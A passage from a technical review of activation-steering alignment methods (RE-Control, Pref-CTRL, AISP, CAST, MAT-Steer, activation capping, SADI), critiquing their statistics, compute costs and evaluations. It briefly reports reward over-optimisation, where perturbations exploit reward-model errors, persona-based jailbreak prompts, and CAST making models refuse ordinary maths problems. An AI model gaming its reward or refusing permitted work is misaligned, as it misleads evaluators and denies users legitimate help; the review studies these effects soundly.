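The paper has no error bars because repeating the experiments would have cost too much. The margins in the last column are calculated from the number of prompts, assuming the two win rates come from independent samples of 300. If both methods answered the same prompts and tended to succeed on the same ones, the true margins are somewhat smaller. Two of the four gains exceed their margins. All four are positive, and they average 7.9 points with a margin of about 3.7, so luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

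The comparison is uneven, though, because RE-Control uses the prompt in every row, while the strongest competitor on Falcon-7B is fixed steering without a prompt. Prompting alone added ten points to the unmodified Falcon-7B, and Kong and colleagues did not test fixed steering with the prompt.

Without the prompt, RE-Control leads the best other single method by 1.0, 5.4, 1.4 and 7.0 points. None of these leads exceeds its margin of error, and their average, 3.7 points, is about as large as the margin for the average. On Vicuna-7B and HH-RLHF, the one-point lead over the prefix scorer reflects 227 wins for RE-Control and 224 for the prefix scorer. Even if RE-Control won on every prompt where the prefix scorer won, plus three more, the difference could be chance, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

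RE-Control's advantage is much clearer in a direct comparison with the unmodified model, where it gains 18.0, 15.7, 17.7 and 14.7 points, about twice the margin of error. Adding it to prompting also gains 7.0 to 17.4 points over prompting alone. So there is good evidence that RE-Control changes responses in ways GPT-4 scores more highly, but weaker evidence that it does this better than every low-compute or slow alternative.

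### What the prompt contributed

Kong and colleagues say that adding the prompt helps RE-Control but improves controlled decoding only marginally. Their own numbers do not support this contrast. The prompt raised RE-Control's win rate by 4.6 to 6.0 points in each setting, and it changed the prefix scorer's by −0.3, +2.0, +15.3 and +4.0 points. Both methods gained about 5.2 points on average, although RE-Control's gain was far steadier. The prefix scorer's large gain came on SHP with Vicuna-7B, where the scorer alone had hardly any effect and the combination was no better than the prompt alone.

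The prompt was also a simple instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. It included nothing about avoiding harm, although harmlessness is one of the two aims of the tests. Kong and colleagues tuned RE-Control's settings on held-out prompts, but do not report searching for a good instruction in the same way. A longer instruction, or one with examples of good answers, might have narrowed the gap.

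GPT-4 was instructed to rate "level of detail" among other qualities, which probably favoured prompting, because the prompt asks the model for detail. The same criterion may have favoured RE-Control. In three of the seven examples that Kong and colleagues print, the unmodified model gave one sentence or less and RE-Control gave a full paragraph. When asked how to wreck a car for the insurance money, for instance, the unmodified Vicuna-7B wrote only "It is not", while RE-Control explained that this is fraud and described what to do after a real accident. RE-Control's answer is clearly better, but without average lengths for each method, readers cannot tell how much of the gain in win rate comes from longer responses.

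### Where reward and win rate disagree

RE-Control looks weaker when measured by average reward. Prompting alone had a higher average reward than RE-Control alone in two of the four settings, Falcon-7B (4.010 against 3.512) and Vicuna-7B on SHP (−4.83 against −5.38). On Falcon-7B, the prefix scorer had the highest average reward, 4.397, above even RE-Control with the prompt.

Under the loss function for reward models, if one response scores $d$ higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is $\sigma(d)$. RE-Control raised Vicuna-7B's average reward on HH-RLHF by 0.320, and a gap of that size on every prompt would mean a predicted preference of 58% over the unmodified model. On Falcon-7B the rise was only 0.073, which corresponds to 52%, hardly better than chance. The corresponding figures for prompting and the prefix scorer on Falcon-7B are 64% and 72%.

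GPT-4 ranked the Falcon-7B methods in nearly the reverse order. RE-Control won 58.0% of comparisons with the references, prompting 52.3% and the prefix scorer 49.6%. The prefix scorer's text was more repetitive than the unmodified model's, with a diversity of 0.648 compared with 0.705, and adding the prompt reduced diversity to 0.571. This looks like a mild case of reward over-optimisation.

Other disagreements between reward and win rate are harder to explain. Fixed steering raised the reward by only 0.010 on Falcon-7B, but its win rate rose by 10.3 points. ARGS chooses tokens using the same reward model's scores, yet on HH-RLHF its reward fell from 5.894 to 5.458 while its win rate rose by 14.7 points. Either GPT-4's scores depend on qualities that the reward model doesn't measure, or the win rates vary more between runs than the number of prompts would suggest. Repeated runs with different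 random seeds would have helped decide between these explanations.

### How strong the competitors were

The comparison with the prefix scorer is the most informative of the four because both methods use the same value network. RE-Control's win rate was higher in every setting, by 1.0, 8.4, 17.0 and 7.0 points.

Kong and colleagues ran both guided decoders with the default settings from the ARGS code, ten candidates and a reward weight of 1, but tuned RE-Control separately for each model and dataset. A single weight is unlikely to suit such different reward scales. On SHP with Vicuna-7B, the prefix scorer changed the reward by 0.06 and the win rate by less than a point, which could mean the weight was too low. With Falcon-7B, it gained a lot of reward but lost diversity, consistent with too high a weight. Tuning the guided decoders might have reduced RE-Control's lead.

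RE-Control alone beat fixed steering by 11.3, 5.4, 8.7 and 14.0 points, which Kong and colleagues attribute to its perturbation changing from token to token. They placed the fixed vector at the last hidden state so that both methods would act at the same point, but the work on contrastive activation addition showed that fixed vectors tend to work best in the middle layers. The experiment therefore shows that a dynamic perturbation is better than a fixed one at the last hidden state, but it does not compare RE-Control with a fixed vector in the middle layers.

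RE-Control's comparisons don't include best-of-N sampling. Kanai and colleagues later ran it on SHP with Vicuna-7B and UltraRM, and best-of-1024 reached an average reward of −1.78, while RE-Control reached −5.67. Generating 1,024 responses takes far more computation than RE-Control does, so the result doesn't count against RE-Control as a low-compute method, but it does show that a much higher reward was available without changing the activations.

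### Running time

RE-Control's clearest advantage is speed. The table shows how many hours each method took to answer the test prompts, using batches of 32 for the methods that support batching.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fixed steering | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
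| Prompting | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| RE-Control | 0.85 | 1.93 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Prefix scorer | 32.13 | 48.13 | 14.15 | 12.16 |
| ARGS | 47.43 | – | 22.16 | – |

On the 1,000 SHP prompts, Vicuna-7B took about half a second per prompt without intervention, three quarters of a second with RE-Control, 51 seconds with the prefix scorer and 80 seconds with ARGS. Kong and colleagues say controlled decoding is 20 times slower than RE-Control, but their own timings give a factor between 25 and 106.

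A rough count of operations gives an estimate of how much of this is inherent in the methods. Counting additions as well as multiplications, Vicuna-7B performs about 14 billion operations per token. On HH-RLHF, RE-Control's 30 forward and 30 backward passes through its 34-million-weight value network take about 4 billion more, so they should add a little under 30% to the computation for each token. The measured increase in time is 42%, from 0.60 to 0.85 hours, and the gap is plausible because the updates have to run one after another. The estimate would be the same if reading weights from memory took more time than the arithmetic, since the 60 passes read about 2 billion weights in total, compared with 7 billion for the language model.

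RE-Control's overhead depends on its settings. For Falcon-7B, the value network has only two layers and about half as many weights, but RE-Control performs 200 updates per token. These updates take about 14 billion operations, as many as the language model itself needs, and the measured time almost triples. Kong and colleagues call the gap between RE-Control and the unmodified model negligible at a batch size of 32. It is negligible compared with the 47 hours for ARGS, but a 42% increase in time, let alone 188%, would matter for a service that runs a model all day.

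By the same count, ARGS's eleven passes per token take about 154 billion operations, eight or nine times RE-Control's 18 billion, but the measured times differ by a factor of 56. The rest of the gap must come from the implementation, and seems to come mainly from batching. The ARGS code handles one prompt at a time, while RE-Control processed 32 together, which lets a graphics processor do much more work in the same time. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) also reports that ARGS is slow. With an 8-billion-parameter language model and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, ARGS needed 63 seconds per response, while best-of-64 needed 7. ARGS is therefore slow for a guided decoding method, and RE-Control's speed advantage over it is little evidence that RE-Control would beat faster ones.

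Kong and colleagues also ran RE-Control without batching, for a fairer comparison. They varied the number of updates for RE-Control and the number of candidate tokens for controlled decoding, and plotted win rate against running time. At about 155 minutes, RE-Control won 75% of comparisons and controlled decoding won 62%. This is stronger evidence of efficiency than the table of hours, though it covers only Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. RE-Control's win rate rose with the number of updates at first but then fell, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the perturbation exploiting errors in the learned reward.

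The absence of best-of-N also matters here. In the 32 hours that the prefix scorer took on HH-RLHF, the unmodified Vicuna-7B could have written about 50 responses to every prompt, not counting the time to score them. RE-Control's extra quarter of an hour would not have been enough for one more response per prompt.

These times exclude preparation. RE-Control has to generate and score the 161,000 training responses for HH-RLHF, then train its value network. At about six operations per weight for each state, the 100 training passes for Vicuna-7B take up to $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, as much as generating another 235,000 full-length responses. If the method is used for only a few hundred prompts, nearly all the computation goes into the value network. The prefix scorer requires the same amount of preparation, ARGS needs only the reward model, and prompting needs no preparation.

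### The comparison with fine-tuning

On Vicuna-7B and HH-RLHF, Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with training the model by DPO and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Both methods used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. The correction had rank 8, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix had 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

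| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.894 | 0.816 | 0.568 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.048 | 0.807 | 0.567 |
| PPO with LoRA | 6.089 | 0.815 | 0.559 |
| RE-Control | 6.214 | 0.824 | 0.579 |

RE-Control earned the highest reward, and Kong and colleagues describe it as "a competitive alternative" to fine-tuning with LoRA. This cautious wording is justified, because the comparison covers one model, one dataset and one reported configuration of each training method, and does not include training all the weights. The prefix scorer's reward of 6.105 was also slightly higher than PPO's, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were not especially strong.

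Comparing RE-Control with DPO by average reward also favors RE-Control, because it adjusts activations at every token to raise a prediction of that reward, while DPO never uses the reward model. When Ashrafi and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026 with a different reward model, RE-Control again earned more reward than DPO with LoRA on Vicuna-7B and HH-RLHF, but all three judge models gave DPO the higher win rate (81.2% against 73.3% with GPT-5.1 as judge). A higher average reward than DPO's is therefore weak evidence that RE-Control's responses are better.

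PPO maximises the reward directly, so RE-Control's reward lead of 0.125 over PPO means more than a lead over a method that doesn't. Under the formula for predicted preferences, this lead corresponds to RE-Control's response being preferred 53% of the time.

Even if fine-tuning and RE-Control performed equally well, the choice between them would depend on use. A fine-tuned model generates text at its normal speed, since LoRA's corrections can be merged into the weights, while RE-Control slows generation by computing updates at every token. Kong and colleagues themselves recommend fine-tuning for users who need answers in real time. They see RE-Control as the practical choice for people who lack the resources to fine-tune or whose objectives change, because a new objective requires only a new value network.

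### The transfer test on HarmfulQA

To test whether RE-Control works on prompts unlike those used to train its value functions, Kong and colleagues applied the value functions trained on HH-RLHF to HarmfulQA, a collection of 1,960 harmful questions for testing language models. They combined every method with the prompt and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of the unmodified model, since HarmfulQA has no reference answers. RE-Control with prompting had the highest win rate on both Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. The paper shows the results only as bar charts, without exact figures, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

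The distribution shift was also fairly small. HH-RLHF already contains many harmful requests, including the question about insurance fraud and another about carrying a hidden gun without a permit, so the value function's training data covered much of the subject matter in HarmfulQA. A harder test would have used a different kind of task, such as programming or medical advice, or users who disguise their requests.

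The win rate also does not measure safety directly. GPT-4 gave a single score for helpfulness, harmlessness, detail and several other qualities, so a method can win by refusing more politely or at greater length than the unmodified model. Kong and colleagues do not report how many harmful answers any method gave. They left out the average reward because the reward model would be inaccurate on unfamiliar questions. The value function was trained on the same reward model's scores, so its gradients may also be inaccurate on those questions. The favourable win rates are the only evidence that the gradients were still good enough.

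## Later ways of choosing the perturbation

RE-Control trains its value network on one reward-model score per response and uses the network's gradient to compute every perturbation. Later, Pref-CTRL added human comparisons of responses to the training data, and AISP replaced the network with a trial-and-error search for perturbations. Other methods return to steering vectors computed in advance, but whether they add a vector, and how strongly, depends on the prompt or token.

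### Pref-CTRL's two added losses

RE-Control's value network does not learn directly from the human preference pairs in HH-RLHF and SHP. Ashrafi and colleagues run the frozen model on both responses in each pair and record the last hidden state at the end of each. They then add two terms to RE-Control's squared-error loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V_\phi(o^{+}) - V_\phi(o^{-})\big), \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = \big(V_\phi(o^{\text{gen}}) - V_\phi(o^{+})\big)^2.$$

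Here $o^{+}$ and $o^{-}$ are the final states of the preferred and rejected responses, and $o^{\text{gen}}$ is the final state of the model's own response. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms.

The margin term is the usual loss for training a reward model, so the value network becomes partly a reward model. The term depends only on the difference between two values, and the network can keep lowering it by raising $V_\phi(o^{+})$ without limit. The regulariser prevents this by keeping $V_\phi(o^{+})$ close to $V_\phi(o^{\text{gen}})$, which the squared-error term fits to the reward model's score. If the model's own response scores −3, for example, the three terms push the preferred response's value towards −3 and the rejected response's value below it. The regulariser therefore treats the model's response and the preferred one as equally good, which they often won't be.

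Both terms apply only at the end of a response. The earlier tokens of the human responses have no target, so the preference data can affect perturbations in the middle of a response only indirectly. The added states also come from unperturbed text, so they do not help the network predict the value of the perturbed states it processes during generation. Pref-CTRL computes the perturbation during generation exactly as RE-Control does.

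### How much Pref-CTRL gains

Ashrafi and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Hermes3-8B (a version of Llama 3.1) on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. They limited responses to 256 tokens and used UltraRM as the reward model throughout. Three judge models, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and GPT-5.1, compared each response with the preferred human response. The win rates below are in that order.

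| Model and dataset | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 |
| Hermes3-8B, SHP | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 |
| Hermes3-8B, HH-RLHF | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 |

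Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control in all twelve comparisons, but by only 1.4 points on average. The largest gain, 6.7 points, is for Vicuna-7B on SHP with the Llama judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the gain for the same model and dataset is 0.2 points, or two prompts in a thousand. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even this gain as statistically significant. A test that counts wins could not support that, because if the methods differed on only two prompts, Pref-CTRL would win both by chance one time in four. A test on the judges' scores from 1 to 10 might support it.

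The three judges are also not independent. The DeepSeek judge is a further-trained Llama model, and both tested models derive from Llama too. GPT-5.1 is the only judge from outside the Llama family, and Pref-CTRL's average gain under that judge is 0.6 points.

On SHP with Vicuna-7B, the margin term alone raised the win rate from 66.8% to 72.2% with Llama as the judge but lowered it from 53.5% to 50.2% with GPT-5.1. On HH-RLHF it lowered the win rate under all three judges. Ashrafi and colleagues attribute such drops to over-optimisation, which the regulariser is meant to correct. The regulariser alone reduced two of the three win rates on SHP, so any benefit comes from combining the two.

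RE-Control may have been at a disadvantage because both methods used the same settings on SHP, with $\alpha = 1$ and 100 updates. Kong and colleagues had tuned RE-Control to 50 updates for Vicuna-7B with the same dataset and reward model, and they found that too many updates lower the win rate. Tuning each method separately could have narrowed the gap.

DPO has a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons, including all four with GPT-5.1 as judge. The clearest exception is on HH-RLHF with Hermes3-8B, where Pref-CTRL is 5.6 points ahead with DeepSeek as judge.

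In that setting, Ashrafi and colleagues also ran best-of-N sampling (they did not state N) and conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a fixed vector only for prompts that meet a condition. Best-of-N reached 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1% with the three judges, and CAST reached 86.0%, 79.9% and 74.7%. CAST beat Pref-CTRL with two of the three judges, without using a value network or gradients. With the Llama judge, all five methods were within 1.5 points of one another.

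Neither the main results nor the appendix includes the unmodified model or a prompted one. The figures therefore compare Pref-CTRL with RE-Control but don't show how much either improves on the unmodified model. Hermes3-8B already follows instructions well and might have won most of these comparisons without any intervention.

The transfer tests have the same gap. Ashrafi and colleagues took value networks trained on SHP or HH-RLHF and applied them to PKU-SafeRLHF without retraining. They also applied the HH-RLHF network to Nectar, a collection of prompts with several ranked responses each.

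| Trained on | Tested on | RE-Control (Llama / DeepSeek) | Pref-CTRL (Llama / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.0 / 73.0 | 83.0 / 75.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.0 / 65.0 | 80.0 / 67.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | 30.7 / 33.7 | 32.3 / 35.7 |

Each gain is about two points. The Nectar percentages are multiples of a third of a point, which fits 300 prompts rather than the 1,000 that the paper reports for each dataset. With 300 prompts, two points is six responses, well within the margin of error of six to eight points. The SHP network also did better than the HH-RLHF network on PKU-SafeRLHF, a test of harmful requests, even though HH-RLHF is the dataset about harmlessness. If these win rates came from what the networks had learned about harm, one would expect the HH-RLHF network to do better.

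### AISP: searching with random noise

To avoid training a value network, Kanai and colleagues propose adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), "pre-logit" being their word for the last hidden state. AISP starts afresh for each prompt. It keeps a mean perturbation $\hat{u}_t$ for every position $t$ in the response, all zero at first, and repeats one round:

1. For each of $n$ responses, AISP draws a perturbation $v_t = \hat{u}_t + \text{noise}$ at every position. The noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of its 4,096 or so numbers.
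2. The model generates the $n$ responses. At each step AISP adds $v_t$ to the last hidden state and takes the token with the highest logit.
3. The reward model scores each finished response.
4. AISP gives each response a weight that rises with its reward, and the new $\hat{u}_t$ is the weighted average of the $n$ perturbations at position $t$.

After 32 rounds of 32 responses, it returns the best of the 1,024 responses it has generated.

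The three-token example from RE-Control illustrates the averaging. The state is $(1, 0)$, token A leads to a reward of 1 and token C to a reward of 2. Suppose three noise vectors are drawn. Adding $(0.2, -0.1)$ to the state leaves A on top, while adding $(-0.6, 0.9)$ or $(-0.4, 0.7)$ puts C on top. If the weights are proportional to $\exp(r/0.5)$, they are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and the new mean perturbation is about $(-0.46, 0.74)$. Adding this mean to the state puts C on top without any further noise, so the next round samples around a perturbation that already favors the better token.

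The weights come from the KL-regularised objective, applied to perturbations instead of text. If $P$ is the distribution of pure noise, the best distribution of perturbation sequences is proportional to $P$ times $\exp(r/\lambda)$. Nobody can sample from it directly, but the Gaussian closest to it has the same mean, and a weighted average over samples estimates that mean. Because AISP draws its samples around $\hat{u}$ and not around zero, the weights need a correction:

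$$w \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\lambda} - \frac{1-a}{\sigma^2} \sum_t \hat{u}_t \cdot v_t\right).$$

When $a = 0$, as in the exact correction, the KL penalty on a Gaussian with mean $\hat{u}$ equals $\lambda \sum_t \lVert \hat{u}_t \rVert^2 / (2\sigma^2)$, which is RE-Control's penalty on squared length with a different constant.

Kanai and colleagues instead set $a$ between 0.999 and 0.99999, which keeps the correction from swamping the reward. A response of 128 tokens has 524,288 numbers to perturb. Once the mean is as long as a typical draw of noise, the exact correction varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 724, while a one-point difference in reward contributes only 3.3 at $\lambda = 0.3$. With $a = 0.9999$, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 and the reward far outweighs the correction, but the restraint on how far the perturbations move the model is much weaker.

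AISP is closely related to best-of-N sampling. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the response with the highest reward, and a single round becomes best-of-$n$ in which noise in the last hidden state makes the responses differ. Even at $\lambda = 0.3$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 28, so a few responses dominate each average. The full method resembles best-of-1,024 in which the later samples cluster around the earlier successes.

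AISP also differs from RE-Control in that its perturbation doesn't depend on the preceding tokens. At the tenth token, for example, it adds $\hat{u}_{10}$ plus noise whatever the first nine are. It compensates by generating and scoring complete responses, so it never has to predict a reward from unfinished text.

### AISP against best-of-N, RE-Control and ARGS

Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024 on 1,000 test prompts from each dataset. They ran the search with either UltraRM or a second reward model, Eurus, and scored the final responses with UltraRM in both cases. The Eurus columns therefore show how much of the gain remains when the search and the final scoring use different reward models.

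| Model and dataset | Best-of-1,024, UltraRM | AISP, UltraRM | Best-of-1,024, Eurus | AISP, Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SHP | −2.38 | −1.39 | −6.42 | −6.17 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | −1.78 | −1.46 | −3.83 | −3.72 |
| Gemma3-4B, SHP | −3.43 | −2.39 | −6.45 | −5.78 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −2.62 | −2.45 | −5.02 | −4.96 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | −3.08 | −2.86 | −3.71 | −3.65 |
| Gemma3-4B, HH-RLHF | −2.60 | −2.18 | −4.82 | −4.80 |

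AISP earned the higher reward in all twelve comparisons. The average gain was 0.53 with UltraRM guiding the search and 0.20 with Eurus, which suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the reward model used. Best-of-1,024 with Gaussian noise but no averaging scored about the same as ordinary best-of-1,024 (−2.30 on SHP with Llama3-8B), so the noise alone brings no clear advantage and the gain comes from moving the mean.

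GPT-4 also compared AISP's responses directly with those of best-of-1,024, on 100 prompts in each of three trials. AISP won more often than it lost in nine of the twelve settings, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by an average of five points across all twelve. Even if the trials are counted as 300 separate comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points, and only the two results for Gemma3-4B on SHP exceed it. On SHP with Llama3-8B and UltraRM, AISP won 51.3% of comparisons and lost 42.0%, so it won 55% of those that were not draws. UltraRM's reward gap of 0.99 would predict 73%, so GPT-4 favored AISP much less than UltraRM did.

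The gain also takes many rounds to appear. With 16 rounds instead of 32, and 512 responses for each method, AISP was ahead in seven settings, tied in two and behind in three.

How far AISP moves the model depends strongly on $\lambda$ and $a$. Kanai and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model on 100 SHP prompts, using Llama3-8B and generating with the final mean perturbation. With the settings they chose for this model ($\lambda = 0.3$, $a = 0.9999$), the divergence was 90.6 nats and the reward was −2.13. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward was almost the same (−2.12) but the divergence was only 19.3 nats, so choosing the settings by reward alone had moved the model much further than necessary. A version limited to 3 nats had a reward of −3.37. By comparison, best-of-1,024 can move at most 5.93 nats from the distribution it samples from.

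The comparisons with RE-Control and ARGS are much less informative. Only best-of-N had the same number of samples as AISP, and RE-Control and ARGS both appear to have malfunctioned in several settings. On HH-RLHF with Eurus, RE-Control's diversity was 0.28 for Llama3-8B, 0.07 for Vicuna-7B and almost zero for Gemma3-4B, which means that the text was almost all repetition. On SHP with Llama3-8B, by contrast, RE-Control moved the model by only 0.17 nats, too little to change much. ARGS scored −11.97 on SHP with Vicuna-7B, with a coherence of 0.07, whereas Kong and colleagues had obtained −5.65 with the same model, dataset and reward model. AISP's large lead over these two methods therefore does not show how it compares with a well-tuned version of either.

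On tasks with checkable answers, AISP with Llama3-8B solved 41.4% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 34.1% for best-of-1,024. It solved 67.5% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 66.0% for best-of-1,024.

AISP takes about as long as best-of-N with the same number of responses. On one A100 graphics processor, a round of 32 responses took 7.75 seconds, against 7.68 for best-of-32. The full 32 rounds would take about four minutes for a single prompt and cannot run in parallel, because each round needs the mean from the one before. Kanai and colleagues shorten this by processing several prompts together with fewer responses each. With four prompts and eight responses per round, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt and best-of-32 took 6.83. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced AISP's time to 7.38 seconds.

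### Deciding when and how strongly to steer

RE-Control, Pref-CTRL and AISP all perturb the last hidden state. Methods that start from a fixed steering vector can perturb earlier layers, where such vectors usually work best. They also need less computation because the direction is known in advance.

CAST, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, switches a vector on or off. It uses a behaviour vector $v$, which induces refusal, and a condition vector $c$, which detects a type of prompt:

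$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\, \lambda v.$$

Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues made the condition vector by generating 4,050 harmful prompts, pairing them with ordinary instructions, and taking the direction along which the activations of the two groups vary most. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the groups. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks the condition at layer 7 and steers when the similarity is below 0.048.

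On prompts outside the training data, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt raised both refusal rates. The check adds almost no computation. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reran CAST from the official code, notes that the check runs only while the model processes the prompt, in the first 15 layers or the first half of a shallower model.

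The result depends on the test prompts resembling the training prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied CAST to mathematics problems and found an accuracy of 0% on both MATH and GSM8K for every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. The training data doesn't determine which side of the threshold a prompt will fall on if it is unlike either group of training prompts.

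CAST also applies the same strength to every response it steers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared it with methods that vary the strength, measuring how well each reduced toxic text while preserving accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, CAST's condition often failed to trigger, and raising the strength could not help with those prompts. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST also lowered accuracy and fluency.

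Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, make the decision separately for each token and each attribute, such as truthfulness, toxicity or bias. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns a vector $\theta_k$ and a gate for attribute $k$ and adds all the gated vectors at one layer:

$$a' = a + \sum_k \sigma(w_k \cdot a + b_k)\, \theta_k.$$

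MAT-Steer then rescales $a'$ to the length of $a$. Each gate is a linear classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. The output should be near 0 when the activation already looks desirable, so the gate plays the same role as the factor $1-p$ in a probe's gradient, which fixed steering discards. Unlike a probe's gradient, MAT-Steer can detect a problem along one direction, $w_k$, and correct it along another, $\theta_k$.

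Training makes the edited activations of undesirable responses resemble those of desirable ones in their whole distribution, not just their mean. Other loss terms penalise gates that open on desirable text, gates that open too often, and vectors that overlap. In a check, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 49.9% to 61.9%, compared with 52.7% for inference-time intervention and 56.1% for DPO with LoRA. It also had the highest scores on tests of toxicity and bias. In MAT-Steer, Nguyen and colleagues edit the activations only at the tokens of the user's query. After the first generated token, the edit can influence the text only through the cache and the tokens already written, so the method cannot adjust the edit if a response goes wrong halfway.

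Activation capping reacts at every token and computes exactly how much to add. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction $v$ along which activations are high when a model answers as its usual assistant and lower when it takes on another persona. Capping sets a floor $\tau$ for this component:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the component $h \cdot v$ is at least $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is lower, the update raises it to $\tau$, provided that $v$ has length 1. In the earlier example of fixed steering, no single strength suited two tokens with components of 0 and 1.8, but a floor of $\tau = 2$ adds 2 to the first and 0.2 to the second.

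Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values in a large sample of responses in many personas, which is close to the assistant's average value. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, because capping one layer had little useful effect. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability changed little. Such prompts succeeded 65% to 88% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and $\tau$ based on results on these same measures, so the benefit on new prompts would probably be somewhat smaller.

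*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary activations fall below the English floor, capping would alter normal responses as well as harmful ones.

Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, dispense with a fixed direction altogether. Their method, SADI, uses about 150 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to find the $K$ elements of the model's activations with the largest average differences. A mask $M$ has a 1 for these elements and a 0 for all others, and SADI scales up whatever values the current input produces there:

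$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M).$$

The perturbation thus changes with the input, which Wang and colleagues intend to help preserve the input's meaning. But the mask records only where correct and incorrect answers differ, not in which direction. If a selected number averages 2 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and is currently −1, SADI with $\delta = 1$ changes it to −2, further from the correct average, whereas contrastive activation addition would increase it.

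SADI still did slightly better than contrastive activation addition in their tests. Applied to attention heads in all layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, SADI raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks from 64.9% to 70.1%, while contrastive activation addition raised it to 68.4%. Two of the seven tasks account for about three quarters of SADI's lead over contrastive activation addition. When applied to hidden states instead of heads, SADI reduced accuracy on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, from 65.1% to 56.0%. On the six tasks that had training data, full fine-tuning averaged 90.6% and SADI averaged 73.7%.

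### Data, computation and layers compared

| Method | Needed before use | Work during generation | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | A scored response to every training prompt; a trained value network | 30 to 200 gradient updates per token | Last hidden state |
| Pref-CTRL | The same, plus preference pairs | 100 gradient updates per token | Last hidden state |
| AISP | A reward model | 1,024 scored responses per prompt | Last hidden state |
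| CAST | Thousands of contrasting prompts; a search for layer and threshold | One check per prompt, then one addition per steered layer and token | Check in an early layer, steering in one or more chosen layers |
| MAT-Steer | Labelled responses for each attribute (1,000 in one test); trained gates and vectors | One gate and one addition per attribute and prompt token | One layer |
| Activation capping | A sample of responses in many personas | One dot product per capped layer and token | 8 to 16 middle-to-late layers |
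| SADI | About 150 contrasting pairs | One multiplication per selected element | Attention heads in all layers |

Capping activations takes far less computation than RE-Control or AISP. A dot product with an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 operations, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion for each token. Capping eight layers would therefore add about 0.001% to the model's computation. RE-Control's updates add between 30% and 100%, and AISP multiplies the total by 1,024.

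The methods that use little compute need someone to specify the target in advance with examples of refusal, truthful answers or the assistant persona. They don't use a reward model, so they can't weigh one quality against another as a single reward score does. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL can optimize for any reward that a developer trains a value network for, and AISP can switch to a new reward model immediately.

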